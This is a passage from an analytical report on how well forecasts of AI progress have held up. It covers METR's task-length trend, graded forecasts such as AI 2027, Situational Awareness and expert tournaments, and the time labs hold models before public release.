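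The 80% measure provides a check that the November change doesn't affect. In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. By May 2026, 14 months later, the long-run rate would have raised this to one hour and the faster rate to about three hours. METR's figure that month was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is closer to the faster projection than anyone should expect from a method this rough, but the 50% figures also favor the faster rate.

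### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew the trend and still chose too slow a rate. In predictions published on 14 January 2026, she expected the best task length at the end of December to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. About three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its task length at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 after finding a mistake in its calculation. Cotra withdrew the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that it was implausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months at that pace. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

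Cotra traced the mistake to a rule of thumb she had picked up from the 2019–2025 trend, two doublings a year. Starting from five hours, that gives 20 hours by the end of the year, and she had raised it to 24 because recent growth looked faster. The 118-day doubling time would have given about 43 hours, and the 2025 pace, a doubling every 3.5 months, would have given 54. She had also started from the beginning of January, although Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the five-hour figure, had come out on 24 November, so every projection was missing a month of growth. She concluded that she should have forecast the next year from the last year's data instead of the last seven years'.

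Cotra's 24-hour forecast turned out better than she thought in February. METR's November estimate of 27 hours slightly exceeded it with six weeks of the year left, and was well inside her original range. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours was for tasks like those in the old set, which METR could no longer use to measure the best models, so nobody can say whether it was too high. Her advice to use recent data goes against Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records improved cost forecasts. Older data helps when the underlying rate stays constant, but for AI the rate seems to have changed around 2024.

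The other forecast came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of a large group of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked for the longest 80% task length that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed and more than seven months before the end of the year.

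Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The median expert's forecast therefore almost exactly matched the long-run trend, even though Kwa and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that the trend might be speeding up. The experts were even more cautious on a longer-range question. They gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have reached that in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Both groups expected growth to slow a great deal, but progress in the first months after the survey opened did not support that expectation.

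### Too few hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's task length well only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. The set included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six tries. METR had timed people on only five of the 19 and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the model's task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the top of that range is 13 months of progress beyond the bottom, so a forecaster starting from this model would be that uncertain about the starting point.

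In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete because there were too few tasks that the best models could not do. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it responded to the problem with new tasks. These help for now, but at the current pace models will outgrow any fixed set of tasks within a year or two, and longer tasks cost more to build and to time.

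The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raised models' task lengths by 28 to 47%. If the testers as a group were faster or slower than usual by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every task length could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected that METR had relied on a very small and unrepresentative group of its researchers' peers.

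Errors like these damage a forecast less than errors in the growth rate do. If every length is 2.3 times too long, a forecast date moves by about four months at the faster doubling time and eight at the slower one, however far ahead the author looks. An error in the growth rate gets worse every year. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but even a 10% error is enough to double or halve the task length forecast for three years ahead at the faster rate. He could not test whether METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, and if it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

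### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Witkin also complained that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer marks them, no one else is involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR agrees with much of this, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The open-ended tasks in its November 2026 report gave similar results. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported.

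In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with records of AI use inside AI companies. He found that in the autumn of 2026, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

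If benchmark and work differed by a fixed factor of 33, work would trail by five doublings, which is 18 months at the faster doubling time and almost three years at the slower one. An author could allow for that delay. Naam's claim about slower growth is more serious, because the delay would then lengthen every year.

OpenAI's own figures are more mixed than that. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the long-run trend on the benchmark. But Naam's figure is for 80% success, and agents seem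 to be improving more slowly at doing real work that reliably. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

A book about which tasks people can give AI without checking the results should therefore rely on the 80% figures and on company records. METR's 50% trend is a better guide to the tasks models will sometimes complete when someone checks the answer.

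### A short record for a three-year forecast

The fast trend began in 2024, so it has lasted about as long as the period we would use it to forecast. When the two are equal, the error-growth formula in the previous section implies that misjudging the trend adds as much to the squared error as future shocks do. The rate has also changed once already since 2019.

A change like that can make a three-year forecast much too low. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a task length of 4 minutes. Nobody had METR's measure at the time, but a forecaster who had known the 212-day doubling time would have projected a little over two hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than five, and would have predicted 12-hour tasks about 17 months too late. It would still have been closer than a forecast of no change, which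 would have been too low by a factor of 180.

The fast growth may not last. Much of it probably came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Laboratories started with a small budget for this and could multiply it quickly. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending and can grow only as fast as the total. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

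Others expect task length to grow faster than any fixed doubling time would allow. Cotra expects this because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. One person has to debug a failing test, but a team can split up a month of programming, and most year-long projects are a series of jobs of a few weeks each. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably and keep good records, they may be able to continue a project of almost any length. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for people who never see the whole might itself take two months. The AI Futures Project similarly argued in 2025 that planning and organising skills, once learned, apply to projects of any length.

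AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If task length accelerates too, its doubling time will keep shrinking, and the projection of 1,000-fold growth in three years will be too low. The seven-month and 3.6-month projections are both plausible, but actual growth may fall outside the range between them.

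## How AI forecasts of one to three years have turned out

METR's trend describes one kind of ability. An author writing about AI two or three years ahead also has to forecast what AI companies will earn, what governments will do and how the public will react, and none of these has a record as long or as regular as the one for task length. Several groups have published dated forecasts on these broader questions, and those forecasts have since been graded.

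### One year ahead

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, closes each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them a year later. They have graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and 48% is hard to judge by itself. Most of the predicted events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, were unlikely in any given year. The writers point out that someone who always predicted an ordinary year would score well but tell readers nothing.

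The grades also involve some judgment. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It counted this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on one web-development leaderboard in July 2026. It also predicted that local opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026. Opponents won primaries, but the new edition came out before the November vote, so the report gave itself half a point.

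The State of AI Report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model also came true too late to count.

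Questions of this kind hide forecasts that were too late, though. A forecast that something will happen within a year is counted as wrong if it happens in month 14, but as right if it happens in month two, even if the forecasters expected it to take all year. A list of such forecasts will therefore nearly always seem to predict events too early.

In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked people for numerical forecasts for the end of 2025, which could turn out too high or too low. It got 421 responses, mostly from followers of its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, published the results in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were fairly junior people in AI with high expectations, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

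| Question | Value in late 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
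| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The FrontierMath median looks remarkably accurate, but people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 had much less left to predict, because o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24%. Percentage scores also make forecasts look more accurate, because a score can't pass 100%. On Cybench, for example, the median was 20 points too low, but it implied that the best model would fail 38% of the tasks, about twice the 18% it actually failed. The revenue forecast was wrong by about the same factor.

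The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons of roughly equal size. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies were already at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which from the right starting point would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, which accounts for the rest of the miss. When something grows this fast, a starting figure that is four months old causes as much error as a bad guess about the next twelve months, and an author working from last year's annual reports will make the same mistake.

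Ajeya Cotra, whose task-length forecast for 2026 turned out better than she feared, came third of the 421 forecasters in the survey. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low. Cotra noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating real-world use. Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. That is a fivefold range for a forecast one year ahead, with a 40% chance that the true figure falls outside it.

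Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions prove little, but respondents forecast models' scores more accurately than they forecast what OpenAI would conclude from them.

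### *AI 2027*

A scenario is harder to grade than a list of numerical forecasts because each event depends on earlier ones. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as its best guess about the coming years. The group drew on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI to speed up its own AI research. AI takes over the company's coding, then improves during 2027 until it far exceeds people at everything.

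The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the numerical predictions for 2025 in the group's AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It scores each prediction by pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the story the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth that much by October, so a rise forecast to take about two months took about six. That is a pace of one third, though the delay was only four months. Pace scores are volatile this soon after publication and become more informative as more time passes.

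Results on the other measures varied. The group predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The group also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group meant to publish, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it did publish, which contained an error.

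The measure of how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies scored badly because the AI Futures Project decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. After the scenario came out, METR had published a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The project's new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its old estimate for the beginning. A member of the project said in a comment that the grade was arguably too harsh, since AI had made real progress during the year from a lower starting point (AI Futures Project, 2026).

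The 65% also depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considered a weaker sign of AI's abilities, so it averaged within each category first. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario puts two years after publication arrives after 37 months, 13 months late. At 75%, it arrives after 32 months, 8 months late. An outside check in the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the scenario had placed in August had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as one month behind. But the scenario was then only six months old. A one-month delay in six months means a pace of a little over 80%, which would put an event due after two years about five months late.

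In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, with a working figure of 75%. It had also dropped some older predictions from the scoring, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable. The largest numerical error in the forecast was about how many Americans would name AI as an important issue. The part of the story set in mid-2026 did worse than the part about coding. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts heavy resources into computing power, and the group saw no sign that this had happened. The prediction that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months was about right, since a later analysis put the gap at seven.

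In November the group concluded that AI was speeding up AI research sooner than the scenario had predicted. Using estimates from METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The 75% grade covered a wider set of measures, and most of those may still be behind the scenario. But the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so being ahead on that measure matters more than being behind on the company's market value.

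The group's members lengthened their own forecasts over 2025. Then in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If an author had read the February grade, decided that forecasts of this kind run about a third too fast, and pushed back every date in the manuscript, the book would have gone to press with dates that the forecasters had given up by the autumn.

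### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its central claim was that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He expected the computing power used for training to grow about threefold a year and better algorithms to contribute about the same again, so that effective computing would grow about tenfold a year. He reasoned that similar growth had taken models from the level of a small child to that of a bright teenager in the four years to 2023, and that another four years would bring another jump of that size.

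*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay with the evidence available by 21 May 2026. By Dubach's count, eight forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight others, mostly political, had failed. Aschenbrenner was right that electric power would limit data centre construction more than chips would, and that the next advance would come from letting models compute for longer before they answer. He was wrong that AI laboratories would merge voluntarily, that Congress would provide trillions of dollars, that democracies would form a coalition, and that export controls would keep getting tighter.

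It is a little early to count some of those as failures, since Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AI development in 2027 or 2028. By November 2026 the government had become more involved, though in a milder way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that requirements for outside audits of AI companies were slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress.

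Readers also disagree about the race with China that the essay described. One commenter on *How did Leo do?*, an evaluation from March 2026, saw no evidence of a race because Chinese laboratories were only copying the abilities of other companies' models and could not yet get capable chips made in China. But a gap of about seven months is small for laboratories that only copy. Even if the essay is right about how close the models are, it could be wrong about how governments respond.

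The claim about 2027 is still unresolved, as it was in May, but it became much more plausible in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust, and Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, concluded from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that everyone should expect AI sooner, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he still put the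 chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that much of the sudden alarm came from people who should have changed their minds months before.

A forecast made three and a half years ahead has done well if informed people argue over whether its chance of coming true is slightly above or below 50%. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done much worse.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

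Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project write about AI because they expect it to change a great deal. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also included people with no such commitment. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

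| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

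AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Specialists had thought this almost four times as likely as superforecasters had, but their forecasts scored only slightly better. If the question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

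Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

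A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either the superforecasters or the specialists. But individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two rules that take no skill, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Institute found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but the median did not beat extending the trend.

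Simple rules did well partly because of the choice of questions. The Institute points out that many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. There was also little room to do better if most of the error at two or three years comes from unforeseeable shocks, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs. Judgement helps only when forecasters spot a change in the trend, and these forecasters tended to predict changes that did not happen. Their climate forecasts assumed that new industries would take off within two years. The specialists and superforecasters in the Institute's 2026 survey on task length made a similar error in the other direction, expecting fast growth to slow.

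A trend can also change without warning, and then a forecaster who extends it falls behind as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which one best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The tournament took place before such models existed. Extending the trend has been a hard method to beat for forecasting capabilities, but since 2022 its forecasts have usually been too low.

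### Five years and more

Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It was called *What 2026 Looks Like* and described the near future year by year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on the post might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Most of the errors he listed were in timing. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

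The post's entry for 2026 describes AI assistants that combine a chatbot's knowledge with the ability to act. That is a fair description of the coding agents in use in 2026, but he had in mind general-purpose assistants, which professionals took up later and less widely. He also expected AI to make propaganda much more powerful, but one of the *AI 2027* writers has acknowledged in the newsletter Second Thoughts that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

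This is the most impressive five-year forecast in the record, but it is also the least representative. People reread the post because it had come true. Many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few readers go back to grade the posts that failed. Alexander was also assessing a colleague, since he helped to write *AI 2027*.

Surveys of researchers avoid that problem because the organisers choose the questions and the people in advance. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new group the same questions. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the group's 90% range. AI was still not beating people at the video game Angry Birds, though the scientists had been almost sure it would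 be by then.

The 2022 group did much worse, although it was forecasting over a much shorter period. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecast and none came later. For eight of the nine, the scientists had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. Their median date for a program beating champion poker players was 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

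Alexander thinks people have a feeling for how far off something sounds and give that distance whenever anyone asks. If "hard, but not impossible" sounds like six years, they will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift his explanation predicts. The few very distant forecasts moved earlier. In 2016 the scientists thought AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, but by 2022 their forecast was 2027. AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad suggests that even 2027 was not too early.

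An author can make the same mistake without consulting anybody. A passage that puts something "five years away" sounds as reasonable in the final proofs as it did in the first draft, even after a year of fast progress.

### Early or late

Broad panels have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. The 2022 researchers and the tournament forecasters did, and the panel that forecast task length in 2026 seems to have done so too. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have mostly overestimated the pace somewhat, by 8 to 13 months over two years if the grades for *AI 2027* are about right. The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey leaned towards the second group, and their median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and close on the other two benchmarks.

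Survey respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 made higher forecasts for FrontierMath and some other benchmarks, but their overall accuracy was about the same as everyone else's. In the tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions also had almost no relation to beliefs about the dangers of this century. Someone's view of AI in 2040 is therefore a poor reason to trust or distrust their forecasts for 2028.

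Forecasts of revenue don't show the split between panels and enthusiasts. Almost everyone predicted too little revenue, including people who thought AI would soon do all human work. *AI 2027* came closest, but its forecast was still slightly too low.

### Ability, money and politics

In its own breakdown of 59 forecasts up to 2024, the State of AI Report did better on industry and policy than on research, which doesn't quite fit the idea that AI's abilities are easy to forecast and its effects on society are not. Counting partial hits as half, it scored 75% on industry (products, adoption and what companies do), 67% on policy and 63% on research. It did worse on hardware (44%), geopolitics (38%) and investment (38%). Geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so one different verdict would have moved either score by up to 25 points.

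The failed forecasts all required several parties to agree. The State of AI writers predicted mergers of chip companies that never closed. Aschenbrenner's failed forecasts included a merger of laboratories and an alliance of countries, and the *AI 2027* group expected the Chinese state to bring rival companies together. A single company can decide to launch a product and usually do it within a year, but any one party can block a merger or a treaty by refusing, and even a willing government takes time.

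Forecasters have also expected the public to react sooner than it did. AI Digest's respondents predicted that the share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem would rise about fivefold in 2025, but it rose by about half. Some of those with the highest forecasts had reasoned that people would lose their jobs to AI and become worried. Each step was plausible, but a forecast that needs several steps to happen in one year will usually be too early, even if every step eventually happens. A book's chapter on what AI can do should therefore be more accurate than its chapter on how voters and governments will respond, and the author should give wider ranges for dates in the second.

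### Weaknesses of the record

Many of these forecasters graded their own predictions. *State of AI* gives a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, and the AI Futures Project publishes its spreadsheet. Others can therefore check the grades, but they may still disagree about choices such as which average to use, which moved the result for *AI 2027* from 65% to 84%. The tournament and the AI Digest survey are better in this respect because the forecasters did not write the questions.

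The forecasts are also less independent than they seem. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis of AI Digest's survey, and Cotra forecast in that survey and has since commented on METR's findings as a member of its staff. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI as a small world. More importantly, nearly all the forecasts cover the same few years of the same boom, so when 421 people underestimate revenue in 2025, their shared error should count as one case. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, the panels would now look more accurate than the enthusiasts, and an author would draw the opposite lesson about whom to believe.

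Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by a smaller margin on AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site's users may know less about it or choose harder questions.

Forecasts also tend to be graded on things that somebody measures. Benchmarks, revenue and the size of training runs have published figures that follow curves a forecaster can extend. There are no such figures for how teachers work or whether people trust what they read, and these subjects fill most of a general book. Even when a figure exists, it can measure the wrong thing. The AI Futures Project recorded its largest error on public attention to AI because the poll it had chosen showed no progress, though the group thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier. The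 poll asked people to name the country's most important problem, and people who think about AI every day may still name the cost of living.

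## How long laboratories hold an AI model before releasing it

Anyone who grades a forecast about AI has to rely on what companies have made public. Companies know more because they have each new model for weeks or months before their customers do. Some of the models available when people read a book may therefore already exist while its author is writing, and an author who knew about them would not have to forecast them.

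The release gap is the time between when a laboratory has a capability and when the public can use it. Its length depends on which events mark the start and end.

### From training to general release

After training a model, a laboratory may let its staff use it, then announce it, then give selected outsiders access, and finally release it to the public, sometimes for a fee. Companies often skip or combine these stages. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-4 and released it to paying customers on the same day.

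Even the end of training is not clearly defined. Most of the computing usually goes into pretraining, when the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems, so a model that has finished pretraining may still be months from being useful.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that in late March a badly configured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the early version, and gave it to a few organisations that maintain important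 software, for security work only. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called the company's first Mythos-class model open to everyone.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use, 24 February | Announcement and restricted access, 7 April | 42 |
| Announcement, 7 April | General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
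| Staff use, 24 February | General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 105 |

Anthropic therefore held the model for six weeks, nine weeks or three and a half months, depending on the stages compared. The wait was longer for some abilities. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the selected organisations. But in Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. From June, most customers could use a Mythos-class model, but not its hacking skills.

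### One result and several release dates

The time until a laboratory releases a particular model also differs from the time until any public model can do the same thing. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. OpenAI said in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

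Google had a gold-level model too. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, that model took hours to work through hard problems, so subscribers to its Ultra plan got a faster version that reached only bronze level, while a small group of mathematicians and academics got the gold-level one. When Google launched the next generation of Deep Think in December, Neowin reported that OpenAI's model was still not public. 9to5Google (2026) reported that an upgrade on 12 February 2026 brought gold-level performance on the 2025 problems to the Gemini app. By that measure, the release gap was almost seven months.

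If downloadable models count, the delay shortens to about four months. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that also solved five of the six problems. An ordinary reader could download the model but could hardly have afforded to reproduce the result, because for each problem the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds.

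One could even argue that there was no gap. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got five correct solutions out of six with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and again with xAI's Grok 4, both of which were public before the contest. They had the model write a solution, improve it, search it for errors and correct them, and they accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. When another group simply had each model pick the best of its own 32 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% and Grok 4 scored 21.4%.

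The ability was in a sense already public when OpenAI announced its result, but hardly anyone knew how to get the models to use it. The February 2026 date is the most useful for a general book, because from then on a subscriber could get gold-level answers without building anything. A book for programmers might reasonably use the earlier dates.

### Seven dated cases

The table lists seven well-known cases in order. The fourth column measures time from the earliest stage with a known date, and the last column measures it from the public announcement.

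| Model | Earliest known date | General release | Months | Months from announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, text | 14 February 2019, announced | 5 November 2019 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4, text | August 2022, pretraining finished | 14 March 2023 | about 7 | 0 |
| o1, reasoning | November 2023, early version existed | 12 September 2024 | about 10 | 0 |
| Sora, video | 15 February 2024, announced | 9 December 2024 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
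| o3, reasoning | 20 December 2024, announced | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Olympiad gold, mathematics | 19 July 2025, announced by OpenAI | 12 February 2026, matched by Google | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The median gap between a model's earliest known date and its release is seven months, and the range is 3.5 to 10. From announcement to release, the median is 3.8 months and the range is 0 to 9.8. Someone outside the laboratories who reads the announcements therefore gets roughly half the warning an insider would, and got none for GPT-4 and o1.

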